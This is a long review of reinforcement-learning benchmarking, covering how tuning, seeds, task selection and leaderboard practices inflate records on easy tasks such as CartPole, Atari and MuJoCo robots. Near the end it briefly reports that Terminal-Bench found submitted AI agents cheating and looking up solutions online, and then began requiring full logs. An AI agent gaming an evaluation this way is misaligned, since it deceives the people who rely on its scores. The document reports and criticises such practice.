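The table gives human-normalised scores. A method scores below its 20th percentile on a fifth of the games, so that column shows how it does on its weaker games.

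| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The dueling network's median score was more than twice that of any other algorithm, including the newer C51, QR-DQN and IQN. The gap is over ten times its standard error, so lucky runs are unlikely to explain it. Double Q-learning and C51 had slightly higher mean scores, but the differences were little more than the standard error. A few very high scores can raise a mean without affecting the median, so the dueling network seems to do moderately well on many games, while double Q-learning and C51 depend more on a few.

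The result matters most for DrQ, a later method that added data augmentation (training on altered copies of the screen images) to a dueling network. Its paper reported an 82% gain over van Hasselt and colleagues' Rainbow but no comparison with a plain dueling network. By Korkmaz's figures, the plain network scored only 11% below DrQ's published result, and 15% above the result Agarwal and colleagues got when they reran DrQ. Most of the apparent gain may therefore come from the choice of baseline, with little or none from data augmentation.

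Korkmaz's own comparison is open to a similar objection. All seven algorithms used the settings from the DrQ paper, chosen there for a method built on a dueling network. These shared settings may have suited the dueling network better than the other six algorithms, so tuning each one separately might narrow the gap. Rainbow was not among the seven, so the comparison with it depends on scores from other studies.

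Korkmaz offers a theoretical reason why rankings should change with the amount of data. For a class of methods that estimate values as weighted sums of *d* features, the reward lost through imperfect play over *K* episodes grows roughly as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,I K,$$

where *I* measures the error that remains however much data the method gets. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the cost of the remaining error. A small model with 25 features and an error of 0.02 loses about 9,000 points over 40,000 episodes, while a larger model with 100 features and an error of 0.001 loses about 20,400. Over 4 million episodes, the small model loses 450,000 and the larger one only 240,000.

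The theorem shows that such reversals are possible, but it doesn't explain all the results in the table. C51, QR-DQN and IQN learn a full distribution of future rewards, while the other methods learn an average, and Korkmaz argues that learning this extra detail takes more data. But plain DQN has the simplest task and came last, so the dueling network's lead must have some other cause, perhaps the way it shares information between actions.

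SimPLe's results also depended on training length. With 500,000 real steps, it did no better than PPO trained directly on the game. Accurate tables at 100,000 and 500,000 steps would therefore support different conclusions about whether a learned model is worth the effort, so a paper needs to explain why its training length is the relevant one.

### Choosing the games

Even a well-established ranking of two methods can depend on the games chosen for the comparison. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, which is DQN with six improvements, by averaging their scores over several subsets of Atari games, with five seeds per game. The ranking changed between some subsets, although one would expect Rainbow to win on almost any of them. The experiment does not show how often a typical choice of games would mislead.

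The scores that van Hasselt and colleagues published are another example. A paper that tested only Alien, Freeway, Frostbite, H.E.R.O. and Road Runner would report that Rainbow beat SimPLe on every game. If the paper instead tested only Asterix, Boxing, Breakout, Crazy Climber and Pong, SimPLe would win all five. Both selections look like a reasonable mix of well-known games.

Kaiser and colleagues trained agents on 36 games and kept for the benchmark the 26 on which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play after 100,000 steps. This rule makes sense for avoiding games where no agent learns anything, but it also removed Atlantis, where PPO scored 34,317 while SimPLe scored 20,993, Rainbow 17,882 and random play 16,492. Korkmaz criticises the rule as a selection bias that later papers inherited by using the same games.

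Software settings can change the task as well. In Atari games that give the player several lives, a program may end the episode either when the player loses one life or when the game is over. Castro found that this choice can greatly affect an agent's performance, and that popular libraries have different defaults. Two papers may therefore report scores on the same game even though their agents trained on different versions of it.

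### What 160,000 training runs show about tuning

Most of these disputes concern a handful of methods. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of tuning across 114 datasets and ten methods that learn offline, from recordings. For most combinations of method and dataset, the researchers trained about 200 policies with different settings. In total, the training took almost a million hours on graphics processors.

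One test compared six methods under the default settings of a popular software library and again after full tuning. The scale set random play at 0 and the policy that produced the recordings at 1. The average, after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores, was 0.47 with the defaults and 0.93 with tuning. If researchers tune their own method carefully and run its rival with default settings, their method can look twice as good without being any better.

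Tuning also changed the ranking of the methods. When Omi and colleagues ran the original code with its recommended settings, BCQ came out ahead of IQL. After tuning, IQL was ahead on the same 49 datasets. The best scores mostly levelled off after 25 to 50 trials per method, but the ranking kept changing on the robot and navigation tasks. Tuning can therefore find a good policy well before it shows which method is best.

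In 92% of the combinations, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate for one choice of settings, but it cannot show whether other settings would have done better. Among the best quarter of settings, however, scores varied about as much between seeds as between settings, so seeds still matter once both methods are well tuned.

Earlier comparisons often placed behaviour cloning, or plain imitation, near the bottom. After tuning, it ranked around the middle on the robot and navigation tasks and second on the Atari recordings, behind a version that imitates only the higher-scoring episodes. The simplest methods in the study thus beat more elaborate ones whose designers had presumably meant to improve on imitation.

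Omi and colleagues also measured how much rankings depend on the choice of datasets. They drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 robot and navigation datasets and checked whether each had the same winner as the full collection. A different method won on both of their summary measures in about 25% of the subsets with ten datasets and about 15% of those with 20. For any of three different methods, they could find subsets that put it clearly in first place. Published studies have used as few as 12 datasets, so an unlucky choice could easily produce a false winner, and researchers who picked datasets to favor a method could produce one almost at will.

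These percentages apply to learning from recordings and may differ for agents that learn by acting. Omi and colleagues also chose settings by testing the trained policies in the environment, which may be impossible when experiments are dangerous or expensive. Despite these limits, a method's score in a table of results reflects both its design and how much effort went into choosing its settings.

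### When every method is near the ceiling

Easy tasks make this worse because they leave little for a new idea to improve. Once every method reaches the maximum score, as on CartPole, researchers who want a winner have to compare how quickly the methods reach it, and unequal tuning and luck still affect that comparison.

The Atari game Pong, where a perfect score is 21, is a mild example. After 100,000 steps, SimPLe scored 12.8 and Kaiser and colleagues' version of Rainbow scored −19.5. After 500,000 steps, Rainbow scored 19.9. SimPLe learned faster, but Rainbow came close to a perfect score with more practice, so SimPLe's early lead is weak evidence of which method would do better on a game that neither can master.

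Speed is also a noisy measure, especially when some runs start with a lucky policy. Suppose two researchers solve CartPole by random weight guessing, with a 3% chance of success per guess, and each reports the average number of guesses over five runs. Their methods are identical, and a single run takes about 33 guesses on average, with a standard deviation of about 33. In roughly 29% of such comparisons, one method will appear at least twice as fast as the other. A learning algorithm may vary less between runs, but it also has settings to tune, which random guessing does not.

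Measuring training in episodes rather than steps can also create a difference between agents. Patterson and colleagues describe one agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring a maze in its first episode and another that finds the goal in 100. In the second episode, the first agent may do much better and seem to have learned faster, but it has had about a hundred times as much practice. They recommend giving every agent the same number of steps. CartPole has the same problem, since an episode can last ten steps or 200 and researchers often report how many episodes a method needs to solve it.

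Averaging over many tasks does not remove the problem. A task that every method solves adds almost nothing to the differences between average scores. Counting the tasks each method wins instead gives tiny differences near the ceiling as much weight as large ones elsewhere. Omi and colleagues avoided this by leaving out datasets that all their methods could solve trivially, but few researchers have the resources to run ten methods before choosing their tasks.

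Nobody seems to have published a count of how often papers claim records on tasks that simple policies solve. Counting them would require running the simple policies under each paper's exact conditions, because a different time limit, starting position or scoring rule can change whether they succeed. The evidence so far shows that false records happen and how they arise, but gives no reliable estimate of how common they are.

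## What do public leaderboards record, and how do they mislead?

The most visible records in reinforcement learning appear on public leaderboards, which rank entries on a task by score. It is hard to learn from these leaderboards how often people set records on easy tasks, because they often mix scores that people obtained in different ways, and few include a simple policy for comparison. OpenAI Gym's leaderboard is a good example because its designers foresaw several of these problems.

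### From scoreboards to a wiki

When OpenAI released Gym in April 2016, it "opted not to create traditional leaderboards" because users can overfit to a particular task or write a solution for it by hand. OpenAI cared more about how general a technique was than about its score. It planned instead to keep a curated list of contributions that showed something interesting about what algorithms could do.

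By June, Gym's website had a scoreboard for every environment. Brockman and colleagues took some inspiration from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, but they wanted "peer review, not competition". They knew that the scoreboards lacked the usual protection against overfitting, a hidden test set. The organisers of an image-classification contest can hide the correct answers so that nobody can tune a program to fit them, but Gym's users trained and tested their agents in the same simulators. Running everyone's code on unseen environments would have helped, but it would have taken too much computing. Instead, they asked each user for a write-up with the algorithm, its settings and a link to the code, so that others could reproduce the score and judge whether the method had overfitted.

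*Leaderboard*, a page on the OpenAI Gym wiki, later replaced the scoreboards. Anyone can edit it, and users enter their own scores. A write-up can be a blog post, a code repository or a short listing, and some entries have none. Gym has since stopped receiving updates. A notice quoted on GitHub directs users to Gymnasium, where Gym's maintainers moved all further development.

### What an episode count leaves out

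For tasks with a solved score, the wiki mostly ranks entries by "episodes before solve". The first entry for Mountain Car is 0, with a note that it uses a preset policy, meaning a hand-written formula. The same user also has 0s for the continuous version and for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged walker. The zeros are accurate because these policies were never trained. They would make excellent baselines if they were listed separately, but the tables put them in the same column as agents that had to learn a policy from rewards. On BipedalWalker, the 0 is in eighteenth place, just below an entry of 47,956, because users don't always add their rows in order.

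The episode counts for learning methods leave out the episodes spent choosing their settings. Suppose a user tries 20 combinations of settings for up to 300 episodes each, and one run solves the task after 75. The user can enter 75 on the leaderboard, even though the search took up to 6,000 episodes.

A few entries suggest that such omissions may be large. The second-placed entry for Mountain Car reads "10 (1150)", with no explanation of either number. If 1150 is the total number of episodes, the entry belongs near the bottom of the table. On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, where the policy lands a small spacecraft, entries of 40 and 90 are marked "without exploration episodes". These counts apparently exclude the episodes the agents spent exploring, yet the entry of 40 ranks second.

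Very low episode counts can also come from luck. Oller and colleagues warn that the count can depend heavily on whether an agent happens to find a reward early. On continuous Mountain Car, an agent that happens to reach the top of the hill in its first episode can start learning from the reward immediately, while an identical agent may go hundreds of episodes without reaching it. The wiki lists counts of 1, 5 and 9 for this task, but readers can't tell from a single count how often the same method would take far longer.

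Acrobot has no official solved score, so the wiki ranks the 19 Acrobot entries by their best average over 100 episodes. Oller and colleagues derived their threshold of −60 from leaderboards, and only two of the wiki's entries beat it. The write-up for the top entry (−42.37) has been "taken down", and the second entry (−59.31) never had one. The best entry with an available write-up scored −61.8. Readers therefore cannot check the threshold that the random networks missed by about 13 points.

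Random weight guessing does quite well compared with the whole table. The best guessed network scored −72.8, which would have ranked tenth. That score was partly luck, but about ten guessed networks of the same kind scored above −79.9, which is still better than eight of the 19 entries. The wiki has no row for random weight guessing, so the people behind those eight entries could not see that guessing can do better.

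### Different tasks in one column

Walker2d episodes normally last at most 1,000 steps, but the top two entries on the wiki, with scores of 7,920 and 7,670, used a limit of 2,000. The other entries have no note about a different limit.

| Place | Score | Noted step limit | Score per 1,000 steps, at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,920 | 2,000 | 3,960 |
| 2 | 7,670 | 2,000 | 3,835 |
| 3 | 7,197 | none | 7,197 |
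| 4 | 7,167 | none | 7,167 |
| 5 | 5,595 | none | 5,595 |
| 6 | 5,317 | none | 5,317 |

If the entries without a note used the normal limit and the robots earned points evenly, as assumed in the last column, the first two entries would drop to fifth and sixth place. The survival bonus alone gives a robot that stays up for 2,000 steps an extra 1,000 points. The leading score for Ant, 9,320, also comes from 2,000-step episodes and works out to 4,660 per 1,000 steps, well below the solved score of 6,000. The user stated the longer limit in each case, but the ranking is not adjusted for it.

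BipedalWalker's table combines results from versions 2 and 3 of the task. Gym's designers had introduced version numbers to prevent this, because scores from before and after a change to an environment can't be compared. OpenAI also warned in its launch post that subtle differences in a task's rewards or actions can drastically change its difficulty.

In CarRacing, where a score of 900 counts as solving the task, one entry of 901 has an asterisk. Its submitters had given the agent extra points during training to help it learn, a common technique called reward shaping, and had left those points in the final evaluation. Somebody who tested the published agent without them got 820. Brockman and colleagues had hoped for this kind of peer review, and it was possible because the code and the trained agent were public. But the table still shows 901, with the correction in a footnote, so a reader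 who copies only the scores will wrongly count the entry as a solution.

### The best of many equal entries

A leaderboard can mislead even when every entry is honest and follows the same rules. Suppose *n* methods are equally good, with a true average score of $\mu$, and each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. The expected score of the leader is

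$$\mu + c_n s, \qquad c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below *x*. The factor $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the chance that all the other entries score less than the leader. For 10 entries $c_n$ is about 1.54, and for 100 it is about 2.51.

The same noise also creates a history of progress. After *k* equally good entries, each has the same chance of being the highest, so the newest one sets a record with probability $1/k$. The expected number of records, counting the first entry, is

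$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}.$$

The wiki's table for Taxi shows roughly how large these effects are. The agent drives a taxi around a small grid, earns 20 points for delivering a passenger and loses one for each step. Even a perfect driver's returns vary because some trips are longer than others. Kyiv Academic University's *Reinforcement Learning Course Leaderboard* gives a standard deviation of 2.71 points between episodes for a later version of the task. If the older version varies as much, an average over 100 episodes has a standard deviation of $2.71/\sqrt{100}$, or about 0.27.

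| Equally good entries | Leader's expected excess | The same in Taxi points | Expected number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 0.42 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.51*s* | 0.68 | 5.2 |

The 27 entries in the wiki's first Taxi table run from 9.23 to 9.716, a range of less than 0.5. Random variation of this size could produce most of the ranking.

A single user can also benefit from this effect, even without competitors, because the score in the table is the best average over 100 episodes. Several Taxi entries list 20,000 episodes of training, which contain 200 separate blocks of 100. A longer run has more chances to include a block of unusually short trips, so it can raise the score even if the driving does not improve. On the Kyiv board, by contrast, the leading Taxi entries are tied at an average of 7.56 with the same standard deviation, probably because equally good policies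 faced the same test trips.

Rankings by speed reward luck in the same way. If ten people solve CartPole by random weight guessing, each with a 3% chance of success per guess, the fastest of them needs on average not 33 guesses but only

$$\frac{1}{1-0.97^{10}} \approx 3.8.$$

If 100 people try, there is a 95% chance that somebody succeeds on the first guess. That person would lead a leaderboard sorted by speed without having learned anything, and no later entry could do better.

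### A claim about published research

Oller and colleagues wrote that it is still common to report state-of-the-art results on trivial benchmarks, and they cited the Gym wiki in a footnote as their reference. The wiki consists largely of write-ups by individual users, some written for practice or teaching. One Lunar Lander entry comes from the team behind a Udacity course. Users could post results without passing peer review or claiming that their method was new.

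The footnote therefore supports only the claim that a well-known leaderboard ranked people on trivial tasks without marking them as trivial. It is weak evidence about published papers. Finding out how often papers claim records on such tasks would require a collection of their results. Oller and colleagues' experiments don't depend on the footnote, because they show directly that CartPole is easy.

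### The end of Papers with Code

For several years, the obvious place to look for leaderboards was Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked their results by task. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026), it began in 2018 as a community project, and both authors and third parties could submit results. It joined Facebook AI in 2019 with a promise to remain neutral and open, and disappeared in mid-2025. Coursera's *Papers With Code* dates the shutdown to July.

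López-Moreno and colleagues count historical benchmark tables among the losses that nobody can fully recover, but the reinforcement-learning tables seem to have survived better. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* preserves a set of evaluation tables, and volunteers have used it to build a replacement site, Papers With Code 2. Under OpenAI Gym, the new site lists 382 papers and 33 benchmarks, including CartPole, Mountain Car and Pendulum.

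Some of these tables were nearly empty. HyperAI's *Openai Gym On Cartpole V1*, which appears to be a copy of one, has two rows. Both are decision trees from the same paper on interpretable policies, with the maximum score of 500. HyperAI's *Continuous Control On Cart Pole Openai Gym* has a single row, with a score of 178.3 for a method called Mean Actor Critic. If that is the original version of the task, the leading entry fell short of 195, the score at which the task counts as solved. Over 3% of guessed linear networks passed that threshold. The 178.3 may be an average over the whole of training, including the early failures, but the table doesn't show whether it is an average or a final score.

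Nobody could estimate from these three rows alone how common CartPole records are in published research, because the site listed a result only if somebody submitted it or a program extracted it. The archive is still a better source than the Gym wiki for claims about papers.

### Tables compiled by machines

Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models, took over the role of Papers with Code. According to López-Moreno and colleagues, its system accepts results only from public models that work with its evaluation software, whereas Papers with Code accepted results from any platform. In a discussion on Hacker News (2026), Niels Rogge of Hugging Face announced a separate revival of Papers with Code. AI agents extract results from papers and build the leaderboards, and Rogge checks the results. He started with influential papers he already knew held records, giving examples from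 language, vision and speech. This method finds current leaders efficiently but will miss simple baselines that nobody considered records.

Wizwand, another automated site, already covers reinforcement learning, but some of its scores are impossible. Its *Cartpole Swingup on DMControl 100k (test)* ranks the method CURL first with 582,146 and EfficientZero third with 81,319, although returns on this task cannot exceed 1,000. The site has probably joined each average to its margin of error, so that 582 ± 146 became 582,146 and 813 ± 19 became 81,319. If so, EfficientZero scored well above CURL, which ranks first only because its margin of error has three digits instead of two. Wizwand's overview of its tables, *Reinforcement Learning*, lists a top score of 27,721,263 for Hopper, presumably for the same reason.

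A lost minus sign can mislead readers more. Pendulum scores can't be above zero, but Wizwand's *SOTA Reinforcement Learning Control benchmarks and papers with code* lists a leading score of 1,378.78. If the true score is −1,378.78, the site's top result is far worse than the −635.3 of the best random network that Oller and colleagues found. Even where the site appears to have extracted scores correctly, its table can be uninformative. For the original CartPole, it lists 48 results and a leading score of 200, which is the maximum.

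A leaderboard can be more useful if it shows simple baselines beside the records. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) does this in a neighbouring field, learning from networks of connected items, such as papers that cite each other. It used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. One baseline is a plain neural network that ignores the connections. In 57.3% of the papers that used a dataset called Cornell, this network's best known result beat every other type of method in the paper. This suggests that the benchmark doesn't test the ability it was chosen for, as when a blind policy wins a simulated battle in reinforcement learning.

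Ritzert also found that 67.1% of the papers analysed included at least one result that was significantly worse than one already on record for the same method. This points to badly tuned baselines, but the figure probably overstates the problem because each result is compared with the best earlier one for that method, and the best of many noisy results tends to be too high. Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons, and acknowledges that the site may merge results from incompatible experiments. The rates were lower for a group of datasets with a hand-maintained leaderboard, so a public record of good results may help researchers choose fairer baselines.

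### Running the agents in one place

Leaderboards can avoid many copying errors and false reports by running the agents themselves. The leaderboard for Hugging Face's online course in reinforcement learning instead accepts scores that students compute on their own machines. In *The score is fake*, a student called xszhou asked why so many people had scored 1,000 on a version of CartPole with a maximum of 500. The organiser replied that they had deliberately not checked the scores, because the board was for teaching and there was nothing to win. The student's objection was that false scores had made honest attempts look like failures. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a later thread started by domimagi, someone replying for the course said that some edited scores came from cheating but that most were probably from students who had retested their agents.

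A leaderboard can even name the wrong task. In the forum thread *cannot find my model in LunarLander-v2 leaderboard*, students who had trained agents on version 3 of Lunar Lander relabelled them as version 2 so they would appear in the table.

The Open RL Leaderboard, also hosted by Hugging Face, tested submissions centrally. A program searched the company's public collection for agents tagged with the name of a task, ran each one for 50 episodes and published the returns (Gallouédec, 2024, *Open RL Leaderboard*). This removed several faults of the Gym wiki. Users could not type in a score, keep their extra training points or choose their best 100 episodes, and every agent on a task got the same version and time limit. The project also uploaded random-action agents for many tasks to show readers what random play achieves.

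The organisers receive a finished agent, which does not show how much training or tuning went into it. A user could guess a few weights for CartPole, upload them and get a perfect score. Comparing that score with a random-action agent's would not reveal the guessing, because random actions do far worse on CartPole than the best guessed weights.

Picking the highest score would also still favor lucky uploads. With 50 random episodes instead of 100, the noise in an average Taxi score would rise from 0.27 to 0.38, and the best of 100 equally good uploads would be expected to score almost a full point too high. Retesting the leader on fresh episodes would correct that error, but not the effect of luck in training. If 100 people train the same algorithm with different seeds, the winner may really have the best policy, and a retest will confirm it, even though everyone used the same algorithm.

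Central testing also does not make a task harder. The board's Atari settings included do-nothing actions at the start of a game but no sticky actions, so agents could still rely on memorised play.

Hugging Face's *Open RL Leaderboard* is no longer active. In July 2026, its page showed a "runtime error" for both the table and the program that ran the agents, and the results had last changed on 7 December 2024. Hugging Face has also archived its Open LLM Leaderboard, which had evaluated more than 11,000 language models, and EvalAI's *Changelog* lists code uploads to that contest platform as deprecated. Running other people's programs takes computing power and constant maintenance, which may be why few leaderboards do it for long.

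An option that takes less work is to ask for evidence of each run. Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents that work at a computer's command line, did this after its community found cheating and agents that had looked up solutions on the internet, according to its *Leaderboard Integrity Update*. Submissions must now include a full record of every successful attempt, and an attempt that exploits a loophole scores zero. Outsiders can use these records to see how an agent got its score, which they can't learn from an average over 50 centrally run episodes. The records still leave out the failed training runs before the submission.

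## Why do researchers keep using tasks known to be easy?

Warnings about easy benchmarks have had little effect. Schmidhuber and colleagues published theirs in 1999, Gomez and colleagues in 2008 and Recht in 2018, yet CartPole and the MuJoCo robots still appear in new papers. Researchers who defend such tasks rarely deny that they are easy, but argue that harder tasks take too many resources to test properly, or that researchers can learn from an experiment even when its score is uninformative.

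### The price of a reliable ranking

Jordan and colleagues surveyed reinforcement-learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference and found that 131 of the 144 non-theoretical ones compared methods by their performance on benchmarks. To find out how many runs a trustworthy comparison needs, they ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, including CartPole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, for a total of more than 37 million runs. This gave them a close approximation of each algorithm's true performance, which they could use to check smaller experiments.

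They combined the results of algorithm *i* into one score,

$$y_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q_{jk}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[X_{ij}]-a_j}{\mathbb{E}[X_{kj}]-a_j},$$

where $X_{ij}$ is its performance on task *j*, $a_j$ is the lowest possible performance on that task, and *k* is another algorithm that serves as a yardstick. The weights $q_{jk}$ add up to 1. Equal weights are the obvious choice, but other weights can produce a different winner. Jordan and colleagues therefore also took weights from a two-player game, in which one player picks algorithms and the other picks the tasks and yardsticks that make them look worst.

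From the stored runs they drew 1,000 simulated experiments of each size and computed 95% confidence intervals. With equal weights, the intervals missed the true scores too often unless each algorithm had roughly 100 seeds per task. At 100 seeds the intervals were still 0.15 wide on average, or 0.18 with weights from the game, for scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1. Finding the best of several similar algorithms could take 1,000 seeds or more, but highly cited papers have often used one, three or five.

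Small tasks run quickly enough for researchers to repeat an experiment many times. Running eight algorithms on 14 tasks with 1,000 seeds takes 112,000 runs, and at a minute per run a cluster with 1,000 cores would finish in about two hours. Training an agent on a single Atari game takes about five days on a specialised graphics processor, according to *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020). The paper estimates that the published evidence for Rainbow took 34,200 processor hours, not counting the tuning, which works out at five runs on each of 57 games. A hundred runs per game would keep one processor busy for 78 years, and the processor alone cost about 20 times the average monthly minimum wage in South America.

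These figures are a good reason to choose small tasks, where a researcher has the computing power for enough runs, but they don't excuse the way researchers often use those tasks. The small tasks in this study also needed hundreds of seeds, so a comparison on CartPole with three seeds is unreliable. Limited computing power also doesn't explain why simple baselines are missing, since random guessing on CartPole takes only minutes. Patterson and colleagues compare a researcher short of computing power to an animal laboratory that can afford only one rat. The laboratory can't run its planned study with one rat, so it has to do different research.

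### Asking how an algorithm works

Jordan and colleagues suggest *scientific testing*, a term they take from a 1995 paper by John Hooker, as an alternative to benchmarking. It uses controlled experiments to find out how an algorithm works, whereas benchmarking tries to rank algorithms. In their survey, 51 of the 144 papers included such an experiment.

Their example concerns exploration. An agent moves through a small grid divided into four rooms. One goal, ten steps from the start, pays 5 points, and another, 17 steps away, pays 10. One method of exploration adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried,

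$$\tilde R = R + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where *R* is the real reward and $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action *a* in square *s*. When $\beta$ was too small, agents tended to settle for the nearby goal. When it was 5, they practically ignored the real rewards until the bonus had worn off. A benchmark that tested the bonus at one value of $\beta$ would have produced a win or a loss without showing why.

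A second method starts more episodes in squares the agent has rarely visited. To test whether exploration improves the policy everywhere or only along the agent's usual route, the researchers measured the gap between the policy's expected return and the best possible return across all squares. Starting in rarely visited squares improved the policy over more of the grid, but to the researchers' surprise, none of the methods came close to the best possible returns everywhere.

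This experiment was possible because the task is simple enough that one can calculate the best possible return from every square of the small grid. The experiment does not treat reaching a goal as an achievement, so it doesn't matter how easy the grid is. The results may not carry over to agents with neural networks, which have to estimate how familiar a situation is instead of counting visits. Jordan and colleagues treat whether they carry over as a separate question to test.

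### What reviewers know and reward

Atari has stayed popular for more than a decade even though its experiments take a lot of compute. Castro suggests that familiarity is one reason. Reviewers come from many backgrounds, and they can judge an experiment better if they understand the benchmark's difficulties and quirks. More of them know video games than know how to steer a balloon through the stratosphere, which is the task in another benchmark. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits Gym and the Arcade Learning Environment with much of the field's progress, because shared tasks let researchers see which ideas worked.

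Castro also blames incentives. The field gives more credit for raising a score than for explaining how an agent learns. Once a benchmark is *saturated*, meaning that further gains are hard to get, researchers have a reason to move to one where gains are easier. This incentive explains why people chase records on whatever task they use, but it can't explain why old tasks survive, because it should drive researchers away from them.

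Pressure from other researchers may keep easy tasks in use. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) calls this pressure "community bias". Patterson and colleagues describe reviewers who demand clear improvements on moderately difficult benchmarks and dismiss experiments on simpler ones as "too easy". If they are right, reviewers help keep Atari and the MuJoCo robots in use, but not CartPole. Castro, like Patterson and colleagues, argues from experience, without data on which papers reviewers accept.

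Castro's main argument is that a saturated benchmark remains useful for understanding learning agents. Researchers don't develop these methods to play Atari well. The games are varied, and professional designers made them for people to enjoy, so no researcher shaped them to suit an algorithm. Castro's own experiments include a finding that would be equally interesting if DQN held no records. Atari software normally repeats each chosen action for four frames and shows the agent the last four images it has received. Changing these two numbers greatly affected DQN's scores on a set of five games. This suggests that a single image leaves out information the agent needs, just as a still picture of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving.

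Saturated tasks are not necessarily trivial. Atari scores are high because learning methods have improved, whereas a guessed policy can get the maximum score on CartPole. Researchers can still use CartPole to study how an agent's estimates change during training.

### Two robots called Hopper

The case for familiar benchmarks depends on researchers knowing what a familiar name refers to. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested this in *Can we hop in general?* with Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite each have a version built on the MuJoCo engine. In the DeepMind version, the robot has an extra joint, the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and episodes continue after a fall.

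Voelcker and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times on both versions, and on a copy of the Gym version changed so that it also continues after a fall. Two of the algorithms, MBPO and ALM, learn a model of the robot's movements and train partly on data generated by that model, while SAC trains only on steps taken in the environment.

| Algorithm | Gym | Gym, continuing after a fall | DeepMind Control |
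|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | solves the task | about the same | struggles |
| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggles | earns no reward |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | about the same | earns no reward |

Researchers would recommend learning a model if they tested on the Gym version but advise against it if they used the DeepMind version, and in either case they could truthfully say they had tested on Hopper. The different treatment of falls explains only part of the gap, because SAC and ALM did about as well on Gym without early endings. A newer model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind version, so that version is not impossible.

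A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, receives no reward and is designed to learn behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In the original Gym experiments it learned various ways of moving, but on the DeepMind version it learned to fall into distinct poses and stay there. Ending episodes after a fall had apparently helped the algorithm learn to move in Gym.

Voelcker and colleagues accept that robots with different joints and rewards present different tasks, but argue that a method meant to be general should handle both. All the settings came from work on Gym, which may have put the algorithms at a disadvantage elsewhere, although moderate tuning did not fix the poor performance of MBPO or ALM.

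*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 from the DeepMind suite. MBPO matched or beat SAC in Gym but did worse on most of the DeepMind tasks, and on six of them it never improved on its random starting policy. Other papers had cited MBPO about 1,000 times, yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that had tried it on the DeepMind suite. Computing time probably played a part. Producing a single graph in their paper would have taken more than 100 days on one graphics processor with the original code, compared with about four days with their faster version.

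The researchers first concluded that the gap between MBPO's results in Gym and on the DeepMind tasks was fundamental. A year later, their paper *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) traced much of it to two design choices. MBPO trains its model to predict the robot's next state and its reward together, without putting the two on the same scale. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, errors in the reward counted for too little, so the model predicted rewards near zero and the agent learned from them. The model also predicted changes in the robot's state, which was less reliable on this task than predicting the new state directly. With both choices corrected, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed, though not on either of the DeepMind Hopper tasks. It kept its good results in Gym, where the flaws had gone unnoticed for years.

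Other familiar benchmark names also refer to more than one task. Patterson and colleagues trace Mountain Car to a 1990 thesis, in which the policy chose how hard to push and received a reward at the goal. Sutton and Barto later changed the shape of the hill, reduced the choice of pushes and subtracted one point per step. Gym then cut episodes off after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues consider this far too short and recommend at least 10,000, because early restarts make exploration easier. A record on Mountain Car therefore means little unless the paper specifies which version it used.

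### Finding faults and isolating causes

Patterson and colleagues point out that "benchmark" originally meant a point of reference. Sarsa(λ), an old method, finds a good policy for Mountain Car in about a dozen episodes with a simple coding of the observations. DQN learns much more slowly and settles on a worse policy, so the task shows that DQN has room for improvement.

Failure on an easy task is more informative than success. Suppose a correct program solves CartPole in 99% of runs and a faulty one in 50%. A success multiplies the odds that the program is correct by about 2 (0.99/0.50), while a failure divides them by 50 (0.50/0.01). A correct program can also fail because of poor settings. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN failed on Lunar Lander with its default settings but did very well after a little tuning.

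Quick feedback also makes these tasks useful for teaching. Students can quickly train an agent, see it fail and correct it, and nobody needs their scores as evidence for a new method.

Researchers can also build an easy task to test a single property of an algorithm. Baird's counterexample, from 1995, has only seven states and shows that temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate of future reward using the next one, can diverge when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. The task also exposes a weakness in a later algorithm, Emphatic TD, which should converge on it in theory but converges very poorly in practice because its estimates vary so much.

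It is less clear how far such lessons carry over to complex tasks. Castro cites the work with Obando-Ceron as evidence that carefully designed experiments on small tasks can yield insights that hold for the full set of Atari games. *MDP Playground* (2019), a collection of toy tasks for designing and debugging agents, warns, however, that only broad insights transfer, that settings chosen on toy tasks will not suit complex ones, and that toy tasks probably miss many of the finer differences between agents.

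### Can a record on an easy task count?

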